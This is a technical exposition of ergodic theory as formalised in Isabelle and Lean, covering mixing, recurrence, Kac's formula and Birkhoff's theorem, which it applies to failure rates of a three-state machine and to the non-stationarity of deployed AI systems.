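Let C be a cylinder that fixes the states at times 0 to n. Since A = T⁻ⁿA, the probability of A given C is h of the state at time n, which is μ(A). So A is independent of C. By the uniqueness theorem for measures, A is independent of every event, including itself, so μ(A) = μ(A)² and μ(A) is 0 or 1. For the stuck machine, the argument fails at the first step because the averaging equations are only h(Normal) = h(Normal) and h(Failed) = h(Failed).

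The table of contents of Gouezel's entry has no chapter on Markov chains. In Lean, the theorem that Marion formalized constructs μ, but the user must still prove that μ is invariant and ergodic.

### Independent sequences, factors and mixing

If the measurements are independent and identically distributed, Eberl's *Theory Shift_Operator* already proves in Isabelle that the shift is ergodic. An invariant event equals its preimage under n shifts, so whether it occurs does not depend on the first n entries. This holds for every n, so the event is a tail event, and Kolmogorov's zero-one law gives it probability 0 or 1. The theory places the shift in `ergodic_fmpt`, but the simplest form of Birkhoff's theorem is in `ergodic_pmpt`, so a user must also supply the fact that the measure is a probability measure.

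We can often show that a system is ergodic by deriving it from one known to be ergodic. Suppose a monitor records only "failed" or "not failed" at each step of the three-state machine. The record is not a Markov chain, since "not failed" covers two states that behave differently. But it is a factor of the machine, meaning that a measure-preserving map φ turns trajectories into records, and shifting before φ gives the same result as shifting after it. If B is an invariant set of records, φ⁻¹B is an invariant set of trajectories with the same measure, so the record is ergodic too.

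In Oettl's thread, Lua Viana Reis proved this fact in Lean and opened a pull request for Mathlib. The proof needed the extra hypothesis that the factor's own map is measurable. Oettl showed why with a cycle of three points. If the factor's sigma-algebra separates only the first point from the other two, the cycle is not measurable with respect to it, although all the other hypotheses hold.

Mixing is stronger than ergodicity. T is mixing if μ(A ∩ T⁻ⁿB) tends to μ(A)μ(B) for all measurable A and B, so events far apart in time are nearly independent. If A is invariant, taking B = A gives μ(A) = μ(A)², so μ(A) is 0 or 1 and T is ergodic. Weak mixing requires only that the average of |μ(A ∩ T⁻ᵏB) − μ(A)μ(B)| over the first n values of k tend to zero.

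Weak mixing matters for redundant systems because two independent machines can each be ergodic when the pair is not. Suppose each machine alternates between Busy and Idle, and starts in either state with probability 1/2. If they start in the same state, both are Busy half the time. If they start in different states, they are never Busy together. The expected share of time when both are Busy is 1/4, which no run attains. One of Oettl's definitions of weak mixing is that two independent copies of the system, run together, are ergodic. The three-state machine meets this definition because it can remain in Normal for a step, which makes it aperiodic.

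There is little support for mixing. Gouëzel's table of contents has no chapter on it, and in November 2025 Gouëzel listed mixing and weak mixing as definitions that Mathlib should have. Oettl also needed sets of natural numbers of density one, which Mathlib lacked in December 2025, though the Isabelle entry has a file on densities. In *Halmos's generic weak-mixing theorem*, Morrison includes the implication from weak mixing to ergodicity in a Lean challenge problem.

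### Maps of the circle

Mathlib has more results on maps of the circle. Its *Ergodic maps of the additive circle* is built on one lemma: if a set is almost invariant under rotations by fractions whose denominators tend to infinity, then the set or its complement is null.

The lemma shows that the doubling map from the background section, Tx = 2x mod 1, is ergodic. The points x and x + 1/2ᵏ coincide after k doublings, so an invariant set contains both or neither. It is therefore invariant under rotation by 1/2ᵏ for every k, and the lemma applies. Kudryashov (2024), in *Groups with dense roots*, extended the argument from the circle to other compact groups. On such a group, the map x ↦ xᵐ, with m > 1, is ergodic if every element has an mth root and the elements that reach the identity after finitely many applications of the map are dense.

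Irrational rotations need a different argument because they never bring two distinct points together. Mathlib's *Ergodicity from minimality* proves that multiplication by an element a of a compact group is ergodic exactly when the powers of a are dense. Mathlib's *Irrational rotation is minimal* proves that these powers are dense for irrational rotations. Rotations and doubling describe few real machines, but they are useful test cases for a new definition.

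### Extreme points and ergodic decomposition

The invariant probability measures of a map form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also invariant. A measure is an extreme point of the set if it isn't a weighted average of two others, and Mathlib's *Extreme sets* has the general definition. The extreme points are exactly the ergodic measures. If an invariant set A has 0 < μ(A) < 1, then μ is a weighted average of its normalized restrictions to A and to the complement of A, so μ is not extreme. For the converse, suppose μ is ergodic and a weighted average of two invariant measures. Each has an invariant density with respect to μ, which is constant almost everywhere because μ is ergodic, so both measures equal μ. Mathlib has this equivalence for finite measures in `Dynamics/Ergodic/Extreme`.

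If a map has only one invariant probability measure, that measure is ergodic. This result does not apply directly to the three-state machine, even though the machine's equations have just one solution. That solution is the only stationary law for the machine's transition table, but the shift on trajectories preserves many measures, including one for every other stationary process on the same states. To use uniqueness here, one needs a notion of ergodicity for the transition rule itself, such as the one in *Ergodic Theory for Semigroups of Markov Kernels*, and a theorem that extends it to the shift on trajectories.

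If a stationary system isn't ergodic, we can try to split it into ergodic parts. The stuck machine has two, with weights 910/911 and 1/911. By the ergodic decomposition theorem, every invariant probability measure on a standard measurable space is an average of ergodic ones, possibly uncountably many. Most spaces used in practice are standard.

Neither library appears to have a completed proof of the ergodic decomposition theorem. Gouëzel mentions it only in a comment. Kudryashov (2024), in *Integral with values in LCTVS?*, planned a Lean proof and asked how to state the average. Gouëzel suggested a kernel whose values are ergodic measures, composed with a probability measure that supplies the weights. Kudryashov had in mind the textbook proof, which uses Choquet theory to represent points of a convex set as averages of extreme points. Mathlib lacks at least part of that theory, since Morrison,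 in *Bauer's uniqueness at extreme points*, notes that it has no Choquet simplices. In Isabelle, Hirata (2024), in *Disintegration Theorem*, formalized a way to split a measure on a product space into conditional laws. This could serve as a first step, but someone would still have to prove that the resulting laws are invariant and ergodic.

If the system splits into finitely many invariant sets, a user can avoid the general theorem by restricting μ to each set, normalizing the restriction and proving the claim there.

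### Starting from another law

A law ν is absolutely continuous with respect to μ if every set of μ-measure zero also has ν-measure zero. Any property that holds for μ-almost every starting point therefore holds for ν-almost every one, because the set of exceptions has measure zero under both.

In an irreducible finite chain every state has positive stationary probability, so the result covers every starting state, as the previous section found for Normal. An event of stationary probability q has probability at most q/p(s) for a run that starts in s. This bound is barely larger than q for a start in Normal, but it is 911q for a start in Failed. An event with probability one in a million under μ could therefore have a probability of nearly one in a thousand for a machine that starts in Failed.

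Some machines start in a state that they never revisit. If the three-state machine spends one step in Boot and then moves to Normal, Boot has stationary probability zero, so the transfer fails at time 0. It succeeds at time 1, and a single step can't change a long-run average. So for claims about limits, it is enough that the law at some later time is absolutely continuous with respect to the stationary law. Further steps preserve absolute continuity, which Gouëzel proves for a single step in the lemma `quasi_measure_preserving_absolutely_continuous`.

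On a continuum, a single point usually has measure zero, so a theorem about almost every point guarantees nothing about a specified one. Choosing the starting point at random can help, depending on μ. For the doubling map, μ is length, so a point chosen uniformly from an interval of width 10⁻⁹ has a distribution that is absolutely continuous with respect to μ, and the theorem applies to it with probability 1. The map x ↦ x/2 on [0, 1], however, has only one invariant probability measure, which puts all its mass at 0. A theorem about μ-almost every point then guarantees a result only at 0, and a point chosen uniformly from the interval is almost surely not 0.

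### Systems that learn, change or face attackers

The most serious objection to using ergodic theory for deployed AI systems is that they are not stationary. They learn from their users, their developers replace them with new versions, and attackers adapt to their weaknesses. A correct theorem about a fixed probability law may therefore not apply to them.

When a system's rule changes over time, enlarging the state to include whatever changes, such as the model's parameters, the user population or the attacker's memory, helps only if the added parts eventually settle into a stationary pattern. It is always possible to get a rule that doesn't vary with time this way, because the state can include a clock if necessary. But a clock never returns to an earlier reading, so by Poincaré's theorem a system that includes one has no invariant probability measure.

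Even then, ergodicity can fail. Suppose an assistant chooses between methods A and B as in Pólya's urn, with probabilities proportional to how often it has used each before and both counts starting at one. The probability of a sequence of choices depends only on how many As and Bs it contains, not on their order, so the process is stationary. Before any choices are made, the probability of choosing B at any given step is 1/2. But the long-run share of B is random and uniformly distributed over [0, 1], because each choice makes the same choice more likely later. If B is unsafe, this assistant has the same problem as the stuck machine, but with a continuum of possible outcomes instead of two.

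Another reply is to weaken the stationarity assumption. A process with law μ is asymptotically mean stationary if, for every event A, the average of μ(A), μ(T⁻¹A), ..., μ(T⁻ⁿ⁺¹A) converges as n grows. The limits define an invariant measure μ̄. Now let A be the event that a given bounded quantity has a convergent long-run average. Dropping the first step of a run doesn't affect convergence, so T⁻¹A = A, and every term in the average equals μ(A). Therefore μ(A) = μ̄(A), which is 1 by Birkhoff's theorem. The long-run average thus converges in almost every run of the original process, even if μ̄ is not ergodic.

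Asymptotic mean stationarity covers start-up phases, daily cycles and systems that stay fixed after finitely many updates, but not every schedule of updates. Suppose two versions, which fail in 0.1% and 1% of steps, alternate for periods of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 steps and so on. By the end of each period, the latest version accounts for about 90% of all steps so far, so the overall failure rate swings between about 0.18% and 0.92% forever. Nobody can rule out such a schedule from a finite log, so asymptotic mean stationarity remains an assumption about future updates.

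Worst-case methods avoid the assumption by bounding every allowed behavior. Suppose an attacker, or a series of updates, can set the three-state machine's chance of moving from Normal to Degraded to anything up to 2% at each step, using the whole history. The other rows of the table stay fixed. Let V be 0 at Normal, 50/461 at Degraded and 460/461 at Failed. For every state and every allowed choice, we can check that

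(1 if the state is Failed, otherwise 0) + expected next V ≤ V + 1/461.

In Normal, for example, the left side is at most 0.02 × 50/461 = 1/461. Adding these inequalities over n steps cancels all the values of V except the first and the last. The last is never negative, and the first is 0 if the machine starts in Normal. So a machine that starts in Normal has at most n/461 expected failures in n steps, for every n and every strategy.

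This proof doesn't assume stationarity or ergodicity, and a proof assistant would only have to check three inequalities and an induction. However, the bound it gives is about twice the original rate of 1/911, even if no attack ever happens. The bound also depends on the 2% cap, which has to hold for every future version of the machine and every input an attacker can find.

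## Proving that states recur, and how often

Recovery needs fewer hypotheses than the other claims about the three-state machine, because Poincaré's theorem requires only that T preserve a finite measure. Ergodicity becomes useful when we ask how long a return takes, and Kac's formula gives the average.

### Poincaré's theorem in four steps

Let T preserve a finite measure μ on X, and let A be a measurable subset of X. By the theorem, almost every point of A returns to A infinitely often. To prove this, let B be the set of points of A that never return to A.

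1. The sets B, T⁻¹B, T⁻²B, ... are disjoint. Suppose x were in both T⁻ᵐB and T⁻ⁿB, with m < n. Then Tᵐx is in B, and n − m steps later its orbit is at Tⁿx, which is also in B and so in A. But no point of B returns to A.
2. All these sets have measure μ(B), because T preserves μ.
3. The first N of them have total measure Nμ(B), which is at most μ(X). So μ(B) ≤ μ(X)/N for every N, and μ(B) = 0.
4. If a point x of A returns only finitely often, its orbit has a last visit to A, at some time n. Then Tⁿx is in B, so x is in T⁻ⁿB. Each of these sets has measure zero, and so does their union over all n.

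Gouëzel, in *Theory Recurrence*, proves the core of this, steps 1 to 3, in under fifty lines of Isabelle.

Stopping step 3 at a fixed N gives a version with a time limit. In Mathlib, if nμ(A) > μ(X), then some point of A returns in fewer than n steps. For the three-state machine and A = Failed, which has probability 1/911, we can take n = 912, so some run that starts in Failed fails again within 911 steps. This is weak because it concerns only one run, and the quickest possible return takes just three steps.

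The proof uses the finiteness of the measure only in step 3. For the translation n ↦ n + 1 on the integers with counting measure and A = {0}, the sets in step 1 are {0}, {−1}, {−2} and so on. Each has measure 1, and there can be infinitely many of these disjoint sets because the integers have infinite measure.

### Conservative systems

Some systems with infinite measure do recur. One example is a queue of repair jobs whose length goes up or down by one with equal probability at each step, except that an empty queue either stays empty or gains a job, also with equal probability. The measure that gives every length weight 1 is invariant and has infinite total mass. From length k, the chance of emptying before reaching length N is 1 − k/N, which tends to 1 as N grows. So the queue empties infinitely often with probability 1.

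The queue has a property called conservativity, which the translation lacks. Both libraries define conservativity without assuming that the measure is finite or that T preserves the measure.

| | Isabelle: `conservative` | Lean: `Conservative f μ` |
|---|---|---|
| If A has positive measure | ``∃n>0. emeasure M ((T^^n) -` A ∩ A) > 0`` | At least one point of A returns to A |
| Null sets | A set is null if and only if its preimage is | Preimages of null sets are null |
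| Sigma-finite measure | Required | Not required |
| Finite invariant measure is enough | `sublocale fmpt ⊆ conservative_mpt` | `MeasurePreserving.conservative` |
| Infinitely many returns | `AE x ∈ A in M. x ∈ recurrent_subset_infty A` | `∀ᵐ x ∂μ, x ∈ s → ∃ᶠ n in atTop, f^[n] x ∈ s` |

In the last row, `recurrent_subset_infty A` is the set of points of A that return infinitely often, and `∃ᶠ n in atTop` means "for infinitely many n".

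The Isabelle definition in the first row asks for a positive measure of returning points, but Gouëzel proves in `conservativeI2` that one returning point is enough. Suppose that A has positive measure and that, for every n > 0, the points of A that are back in A after n steps form a null set. Remove all these null sets from A. The remaining set has positive measure and none of its points ever returns to it, so the weaker condition fails for that set. The documentation of Mathlib's *Conservative systems* also lists apparently stronger properties that follow from its definition. One is that if A has positive measure, then A ∩ T⁻ⁿA has positive measure for infinitely many n.

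The difference in the second row also disappears for conservative systems. If T⁻¹A were null while A was not, then T⁻ⁿA would be null for every n > 0, and A could not recur. The On/Off system from the previous section, which satisfies Lean's `QuasiErgodic` but not Isabelle's `qmpt`, is therefore not conservative in either library.

The Isabelle theorem called `Poincare_recurrence_thm` assumes that the system is conservative, and Gouëzel's comment describes it as essentially trivial in that setting. The substantial step for anyone auditing the proof is the `sublocale` declaration in the table, which has no theorem name. It makes every result about conservative systems available for a map that preserves a finite measure.

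These theorems require choosing A in advance. For a system with a continuous state, such as a robot arm, we may instead want to know whether it returns close to its starting state. Mathlib includes this result as `Conservative.ae_frequently_mem_of_mem_nhds`: almost every point returns to each of its neighborhoods infinitely often. The theorem assumes that countably many open sets generate the topology. Without this assumption, there could be uncountably many sets to check, and a union of uncountably many null sets need not be null.

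Conservativity has several other consequences that are useful for long-running machines:

- **Periodic inspection.** If T is conservative, so is Tᴺ. An inspector who checks the three-state machine every 1,000 steps, and finds it in Failed on the first visit, will almost surely find it there on infinitely many later visits. With a finite invariant measure this is just Poincaré's theorem for Tᴺ. In general, Gouëzel chooses waiting times n₁, n₂, ... such that A recurs after any consecutive block of them. Two of the running totals must leave the same remainder when divided by N, so the block between them adds up to a multiple of N.
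- **Total cost.** If f is a nonnegative cost, then the sum of f(Tⁿx) over all n is infinite for almost every x with f(x) > 0. The orbit returns infinitely often to a set where the cost exceeds some fixed positive amount.
- **Wear.** If a real-valued quantity never increases from one step to the next, then it is constant along almost every orbit. Otherwise it would drop below some level c with positive probability, and those orbits could never get back to c. A model in which a battery only drains, or a part only wears out, therefore has no invariant probability measure unless the draining or the wear has probability zero.

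The last of these is a quick way to reject a claim of stationarity before trying to prove it.

### Return times and the induced map

The return time τ(x) of a point x in A is the smallest n ≥ 1 with Tⁿx in A. Gouëzel defines `return_time_function A` to be this number at points of A that return, and 0 everywhere else. This junk value can make a specification true for the wrong reason. In the translation of the integers, no orbit returns to {0}, so the function for {0} is 0 at every point, and the claim that the return time never exceeds 10 is provable. The function also doesn't measure the time to a first failure. For a run of the three-state machine that starts in Normal, the return time to Failed is 0 because the run doesn't start in Failed.

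The induced map T_A sends each x in A to the next point of its orbit that lies in A. For A = Failed, it goes from one failure to the next. The formal version sets T_A(x) = x if x is outside A or never returns to A. Gouëzel proves that if T is conservative and measure-preserving, then so is T_A on A.

This theorem shows that the intervals between failures form a stationary process if we start at a typical failure, meaning that we condition μ on A. The tenth interval has the same distribution as the first, though the intervals need not be independent. The time until the k-th return is the Birkhoff sum of τ over k steps of T_A, so later theorems about averages apply to the intervals. The induced map also reduces many questions about infinite measures to questions about finite ones, since A can have finite measure even when X does not, as in the repair queue, where the runs that start with an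 empty queue have measure 1.

### Kac's formula

Kac's formula gives the integral of the return time:

∫_A τ dμ = μ(the set of points whose orbits ever reach A).

When μ is finite, we can prove it by counting in two ways. Let Eₙ be the set of points whose orbit first visits A at time n, counting time 0, so that E₀ = A. Let Rₙ be the set of points of A with return time n. Now suppose that Tx is in Eₙ. If x is outside A, its own first visit is at time n + 1. If x is in A, its return time is n + 1. So T⁻¹Eₙ is the disjoint union of Eₙ₊₁ and Rₙ₊₁, and because T preserves μ,

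μ(Eₙ) = μ(Eₙ₊₁) + μ(Rₙ₊₁).

Applying this equation repeatedly, up to some later time N, gives

μ(Eₙ) = μ(E_N) + μ(Rₙ₊₁) + ... + μ(R_N).

The sets E_N are disjoint and have finite total measure, so μ(E_N) tends to zero as N grows. Therefore μ(Eₙ) is the measure of the points of A that return after more than n steps. (For n = 0, the points of A that return have the same measure as A, which is Poincaré's theorem again.) When these equations are summed over all n ≥ 0, the left side is the measure of the set of points that ever reach A. On the right, R₁ appears once, R₂ twice and R_k k times, so the sum is the integral of τ.

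With an infinite measure, μ(E_N) need not obviously tend to zero. Gouëzel covers this case by first proving that, when A has finite measure, most points of T⁻ᴺA have already visited A many times before time N, if N is large. The resulting theorem, `kac_formula_nonergodic`, holds for any conservative measure-preserving map:

``(∫⁺y. return_time_function A y ∂M) = emeasure M (⋃n. (T^^n)--`A)``

In an ergodic system of total measure 1, almost every orbit reaches any given set A of positive measure, so both sides equal 1. The left side averages the return time over the whole space, and the return time is 0 outside A. Dividing by μ(A) therefore gives the mean return time for orbits that start in A, which is 1/μ(A).

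For the stuck machine from the previous section, only runs that start in Failed reach it, so the right side is 1/911 and the mean return time is 1, as it should be. In the repair queue, almost every run reaches the empty state, so the right side is infinite, while the set of runs that start empty has measure 1. The queue always empties again, but it takes infinitely long on average, which a proof of recurrence alone would not show.

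### Checking the formula on the three-state machine

For Failed, Kac's formula gives a mean return time of 911 steps. We can check this without ergodic theory. Let h_N and h_D be the expected numbers of steps to reach Failed from Normal and from Degraded. Looking one step ahead gives

h_N = 1 + 0.99 h_N + 0.01 h_D and h_D = 1 + 0.8 h_N + 0.1 h_D.

The first equation simplifies to h_N = 100 + h_D. Substituting this into the second gives h_D = 810, so h_N = 910. A failed machine takes one step to get to Normal and then 910 more on average to fail again, for a total of 911.

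Gouëzel proves a more general formula that replaces the count of steps with any nonnegative quantity f. The sum of f from one visit to A until just before the next, integrated over A, equals the integral of f over all points that ever reach A. So in an ergodic system, the average total of f per cycle is the integral of f divided by μ(A). Between one failure and the next, the machine spends an average of (10/911)/(1/911) = 10 steps in Degraded, as expected, since each step in Degraded has a one in ten chance of leading to Failed.

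The general formula also gives the average length of an incident, which the mean return time to Normal measures badly. That mean is 911/900, or about 1.01 steps, but 99% of the returns consist of staying in Normal for another step. Let A mark the last Normal step before each incident, which has probability 9/911, and let f count steps outside Normal, which have probability 11/911. The average incident then lasts 11/9 steps, or about 1.2.

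### What a mean return time leaves open

Kac's formula gives the average length of intervals that begin with a visit to A, but it does not bound any single interval. For the three-state machine, the median interval between failures is 632 steps, and about 4% of intervals are longer than 3,000 steps.

The formula can also give the same result for systems with very different patterns of failure. Consider two more machines, each of which moves through a fixed cycle of states, starting from a uniformly random one. The regular machine has 911 states, one of which is a failure. The bursty machine has 9,110 states, including ten consecutive failures. Like the three-state machine, both are ergodic and fail in 1/911 of their steps.

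| Machine | Mean interval between failures | Intervals of 100 steps or fewer | Mean wait for a failure from a random time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 911 | 0% | 455 |
| Three-state | 911 | 10% | 908 |
| Bursty | 911 | 90% | 4,546 |

The waits in the last column differ because someone who arrives at a random time is more likely to arrive during a long interval than a short one. The proof of Kac's formula shows that a stationary run first fails at time n with probability μ(A) times the chance that an interval between failures is longer than n. Any of these machines would satisfy a contract that requires an average of 911 steps between failures. If ten failures in a row would exhaust the spare parts, the contract should specify the distribution of the intervals or the probability of a burst.

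Harmful states recur just as desirable ones do, and in an ergodic system Kac's formula gives the average time between recurrences. If a controller takes 1,000 steps per second, an event with a probability of one in a billion per step happens about every 12 days on average.

The same is true of any finite sequence of states. The shortest possible gap between failures occurs in the sequence Failed, Normal, Degraded, Failed, which has probability 0.01 × 0.1/911, so the machine begins it every 911,000 steps on average. For a machine that runs indefinitely, the relevant comparison is between this figure and the machine's service life, though designers sometimes dismiss such a sequence because it is unlikely at any given time.

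### Kac's formula in Lean, and multiple recurrence

Mathlib does not appear to have Kac's formula, so a Lean user who needs it would have to define the return time and formalize a proof. For a finite measure, the argument above would suffice. It uses only countable additivity, the invariance of μ and one identity between sets.

Lean does have checked proofs of some much harder recurrence theorems. In 1977 Furstenberg proved that if T preserves a probability measure and μ(A) > 0, then for every d ≥ 1 there is an n ≥ 1 with

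μ(A ∩ T⁻ⁿA ∩ T⁻²ⁿA ∩ ... ∩ T⁻ᵈⁿA) > 0.

So with positive probability the system is in A at d + 1 equally spaced times. The case d = 1 follows from the argument for Poincaré's theorem, which shows that two of the preimages of A must overlap. That argument doesn't produce three preimages at equally spaced times that all overlap, which d = 2 needs.

The theorem is fairly easy to prove for two kinds of system. If T mixes strongly enough, as the three-state machine does, events far apart in time are nearly independent, so the probability is close to μ(A)ᵈ⁺¹ for large n. If T is an irrational rotation and A is an arc, we can choose n so that n steps bring every point almost back to where it started, and then 2n, 3n, ..., dn steps do too. According to the proof outline in *Problems*, the catalog of the lean-eval benchmark for Lean provers, Furstenberg's proof builds a general system out of layers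 that each behave in one of these two ways. Furstenberg used the theorem to give a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, that every set of integers with positive upper density contains arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions.

By late November 2026, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover had proved the multiple recurrence theorem in Lean, according to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*. ByteDance's Seed Prover had already proved a topological counterpart, due to Furstenberg and Weiss, by June, according to lean-eval. By that theorem, for every homeomorphism T (a continuous map with a continuous inverse) of a nonempty compact metric space, there is a point x such that for every d, there are increasing times n₁, n₂, ... along which Tⁿx, T²ⁿx, ..., Tᵈⁿx all converge to x.

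The topological theorem can fail on a compact space without a metric, and lean-eval gives a counterexample in its notes on the problem. The theorem's conclusion is about a single point, which might have probability zero, so it does not show how a typical run behaves.

Seed Prover also proved the Rokhlin lemma, which is more closely related to return times. It applies to measure-preserving maps of standard probability spaces for which almost no point is periodic. For any n and ε > 0, it gives n disjoint sets that together cover all but ε of the space, with T mapping each set into the next. The lemma yields sets of probability close to 1/n that no orbit revisits in fewer than n steps. Neither it nor the multiple recurrence theorems put an upper limit on how long a particular machine takes to return, so Kac's formula is more useful for that.

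## Proving a long-run average in Isabelle: Birkhoff's theorem

A requirement that a machine spend at most 0.2% of its time in the Failed state is about the one run that actually happens. Birkhoff's theorem is the usual way to prove that a system meets such a requirement, because in an ergodic system of total measure 1 the Birkhoff averages of a function f converge to its integral.

### The theorem and its hypotheses

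Gouëzel proves the theorem first for any map that preserves a finite measure, and then derives simpler versions for ergodic systems.

| Theorem | Locale | Type of convergence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `birkhoff_theorem_AE_nonergodic` | `fmpt` | For almost every x | `real_cond_exp M Invariants f x` |
| `birkhoff_theorem_L1_nonergodic` | `fmpt` | In L¹ | The same |
| `birkhoff_theorem_AE` | `ergodic_pmpt` | For almost every x | `∫x. f x ∂M` |
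| `birkhoff_theorem_L1` | `ergodic_pmpt` | In L¹ | The same |

Convergence in L¹ means that the distance between the average and its limit, integrated over all starting points, tends to zero.

The limit in the first two rows is the conditional expectation of f on the invariant sigma-algebra, written f* below. Up to a set of measure zero, f* is the only function that is measurable with respect to `Invariants` and has the same integral as f over every invariant set. Because it is measurable with respect to `Invariants`, its value does not change along an orbit. If the space splits into finitely many ergodic parts of positive measure, f* is constant on each part and equals the mean of f there. For the assistant that chooses between methods A and B as in Pólya's urn, if f is 1 when the choice is B and 0 otherwise, f* is the long-run share of B in that run.

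In an ergodic system, f* is constant almost everywhere. Since f* has the same total integral as f, the constant is the integral of f divided by the total measure. Gouëzel proves this in the lemma `Invariants_cond_exp_is_integral_fmpt`, which is the only extra step needed to derive the ergodic theorems from the general ones.

All four theorems assume `integrable M f`, which in Isabelle includes measurability. They also assume a finite measure, because otherwise a limit f* with the required properties may not exist. In an ergodic system of infinite measure, f* would have to be a constant with the same integral as f, but no constant has a finite positive integral over such a space.

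Finally, f must be real-valued. If f takes values in ℝⁿ, a user can apply the theorem to each coordinate. For functions with values in a more general normed space, Gouëzel outlined an argument in a 2023 discussion with Kudryashov. It starts by approximating f with a function that takes finitely many values, leaving an error v of small L¹ norm. By the real-valued theorem, the averages of the approximation converge, and the averages of the norm of v converge to something small. The averages of f therefore cannot oscillate by much in the long run, and letting the error shrink to zero shows that they converge.

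### The proof

The Isabelle proof follows the argument in Katok and Hasselblatt's textbook on dynamical systems. It has two lemmas and a short conclusion. (The comment that introduces the proof calls the lemmas `birkhoff_lemma1` and `birkhoff_lemma`, but their actual names are `birkhoff_aux1` and `birkhoff_aux2`. Isabelle doesn't check comments.)

The first lemma concerns an integrable function g. For example, if g is the amount by which a machine's cost at each step exceeds some allowance, then the Birkhoff sum Sₙg is the total excess after n steps. Let A be the set of starting points for which the sums Sₙg have no upper bound as n grows. The lemma states that A is invariant and that the integral of g over A is at least zero.

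Invariance is easy. Since Sₙ₊₁g(x) = g(x) + Sₙg(Tx), the overdraft from x is unbounded exactly when the overdraft from Tx is.

For the integral, let Fₙ(x) be the largest of 0, S₁g(x), ..., Sₙg(x), which is the worst overdraft in the first n steps. Separating the first step from the rest gives Fₙ₊₁(x) = max(0, g(x) + Fₙ(Tx)), and subtracting Fₙ(Tx) from both sides gives

Fₙ₊₁(x) − Fₙ(Tx) = max(−Fₙ(Tx), g(x)).

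Because Fₙ is never negative, the right side lies between −|g(x)| and |g(x)|. If x is in A, then Tx is too, so Fₙ(Tx) grows without bound and the right side equals g(x) from some n on. Since |g| is integrable and bounds the whole sequence, the dominated convergence theorem lets us exchange the limit and the integral. So the integral of Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ∘T over A tends to the integral of g over A.

But T preserves μ and A is invariant, so Fₙ∘T and Fₙ have the same integral over A. The integral of Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ∘T over A is therefore the integral of Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ, which is at least zero because the worst overdraft so far can only increase with n. Its limit, the integral of g over A, must then be at least zero as well. (A similar argument gives the maximal inequality, which bounds the chance that an average ever exceeds a given level.)

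The second lemma applies the first to g = f − f* − ε for some ε > 0. The allowance is now the claimed limit plus a small margin. As A is invariant, f and f* have the same integral over it, so the integral of g over A is −εμ(A). By the first lemma this is at least zero, which forces μ(A) = 0. For almost every x there is thus a number C with Sₙg(x) ≤ C for all n. Since f* is constant along the orbit,

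Sₙf(x)/n = Sₙg(x)/n + f*(x) + ε ≤ C/n + f*(x) + ε.

The limsup of the averages is the largest value they approach infinitely often. This inequality makes it at most f*(x) + ε. Taking ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on discards only countably many null sets, so the limsup is at most f*(x) almost everywhere.

The last step applies the same result to −f. The averages of −f have limsup at most −f*, so the averages of f have liminf at least f*. Since their limsup is at most f*, the averages converge to f*.

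In the proof, measure preservation lets us replace Fₙ∘T by Fₙ under the integral, integrability supplies the dominating function, and finiteness of the measure makes the constant ε integrable. The theorem gives no rate of convergence because C depends on the starting point and the proof puts no bound on its size.

Gouëzel proves L¹ convergence with Scheffé's lemma, which states that nonnegative functions converging almost everywhere also converge in L¹ if their integrals do not exceed that of the limit. The lemma applies when f is nonnegative, because every Birkhoff average then has the same integral as f, and so does the limit f*. A general f is the difference of two nonnegative functions, so the result extends to it. Gouëzel considered the more familiar method of truncating f and then removing the truncation, but judged it more tedious to formalize.

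L¹ convergence matters when a claim is about expected values. In an earlier section, the robot arm's error tended to zero in almost every run while its expected size grew. Birkhoff averages, however, converge in L¹ as well as in almost every run, so the expected distance between the running share of failures and its limit tends to zero. At a late enough step, nearly all machines in a fleet therefore have a share close to the limit.

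### Shares of time and costs

Once the three-state machine is proved to belong to `ergodic_pmpt`, applying `birkhoff_theorem_AE` with the function `failed` from the earlier specification as f leaves two small goals. The first is that `failed` is integrable, which holds because it is measurable and bounded on a space of finite measure. The second is that its integral is the stationary probability of Failed, 1/911. So in almost every run the share of time in Failed tends to 1/911, which is below the required 0.2%.

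The function f can depend on more than the current state. Let f be 1 if the run starts with Normal, Degraded, Failed, and 0 otherwise. Its integral is the probability of that sequence, 0.9/911. Failures of any kind make up 1/911 of all steps, so in almost every run, 90% of failures in the long run come after a single step in Degraded. An operator who relies on Degraded as a warning will usually have one step to respond.

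Costs work the same way. Suppose that a step costs 1 in Normal, 20 in Degraded and 5,000 in Failed. The long-run cost per step is then

(900 × 1 + 10 × 20 + 1 × 5,000)/911 ≈ 6.70,

of which failures account for 82%. The cost per cycle, from one failure to just before the next, also converges in almost every run, to 911 times this amount, or 6,100. In `Invariants_cond_exp_induced_map`, Gouëzel proves a version of this relation that needs no ergodicity: for almost every starting point in a set, the long-run cost per return to the set is the long-run cost per step times the long-run mean return time.

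A user who can't prove ergodicity can still get a bound from the general theorem. The integral of f* equals that of f, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that the long-run share of failures is at least c is at most (1/911)/c. For example, if all we know is that a stationary machine has a 1/911 chance of being in Failed at each step, we can guarantee that at most about 11% of such machines spend 1% or more of their time there. We can't improve this bound without more information, because 11% of the machines might spend 1% of their steps in Failed and the rest none.

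### A cost with no mean

Now suppose that each failure of the three-state machine incurs a repair bill of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, independently of everything else. Each possible bill contributes 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite. The cost is not integrable, so Birkhoff's theorem does not apply.

The theorem does apply to an insured machine whose owner pays at most 2ᵐ per failure. The mean payment is m + 1, so with a cap of 2²⁰, about a million, the owner pays an average of 21 per failure in the long run. Whatever the cap, the uninsured owner pays at least as much, so in almost every run the uninsured owner's average payment tends to infinity.

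The problem is hard to see in a record of past bills, because the average bill typically grows like the base-2 logarithm of the number of failures, from around 10 after a thousand failures to around 20 after a million. Someone who assumes integrability and estimates the mean from such a record will get a plausible number, even though the true mean is infinite.

A similar mistake is possible in Isabelle, because its integral for real-valued functions has the junk value 0 when the function is not integrable. A specification that requires `∫x. cost x ∂M` to be at most 10 would be provable for the uninsured machine. The integral for nonnegative extended reals, which Isabelle writes with a superscript plus sign, correctly gives infinity. If a cost can be both positive and negative, the averages may not converge. For example, the average of n independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution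 as a single one for every n.

Another lemma in the entry, `limit_foTn_over_n'`, shows that if f is integrable, then f(Tⁿx)/n tends to zero for almost every x, so the bill at a single late step is small compared with the number of steps taken. Integrability therefore rules out the behaviour of the uninsured machine, where single bills larger than the number of steps so far keep occurring forever.

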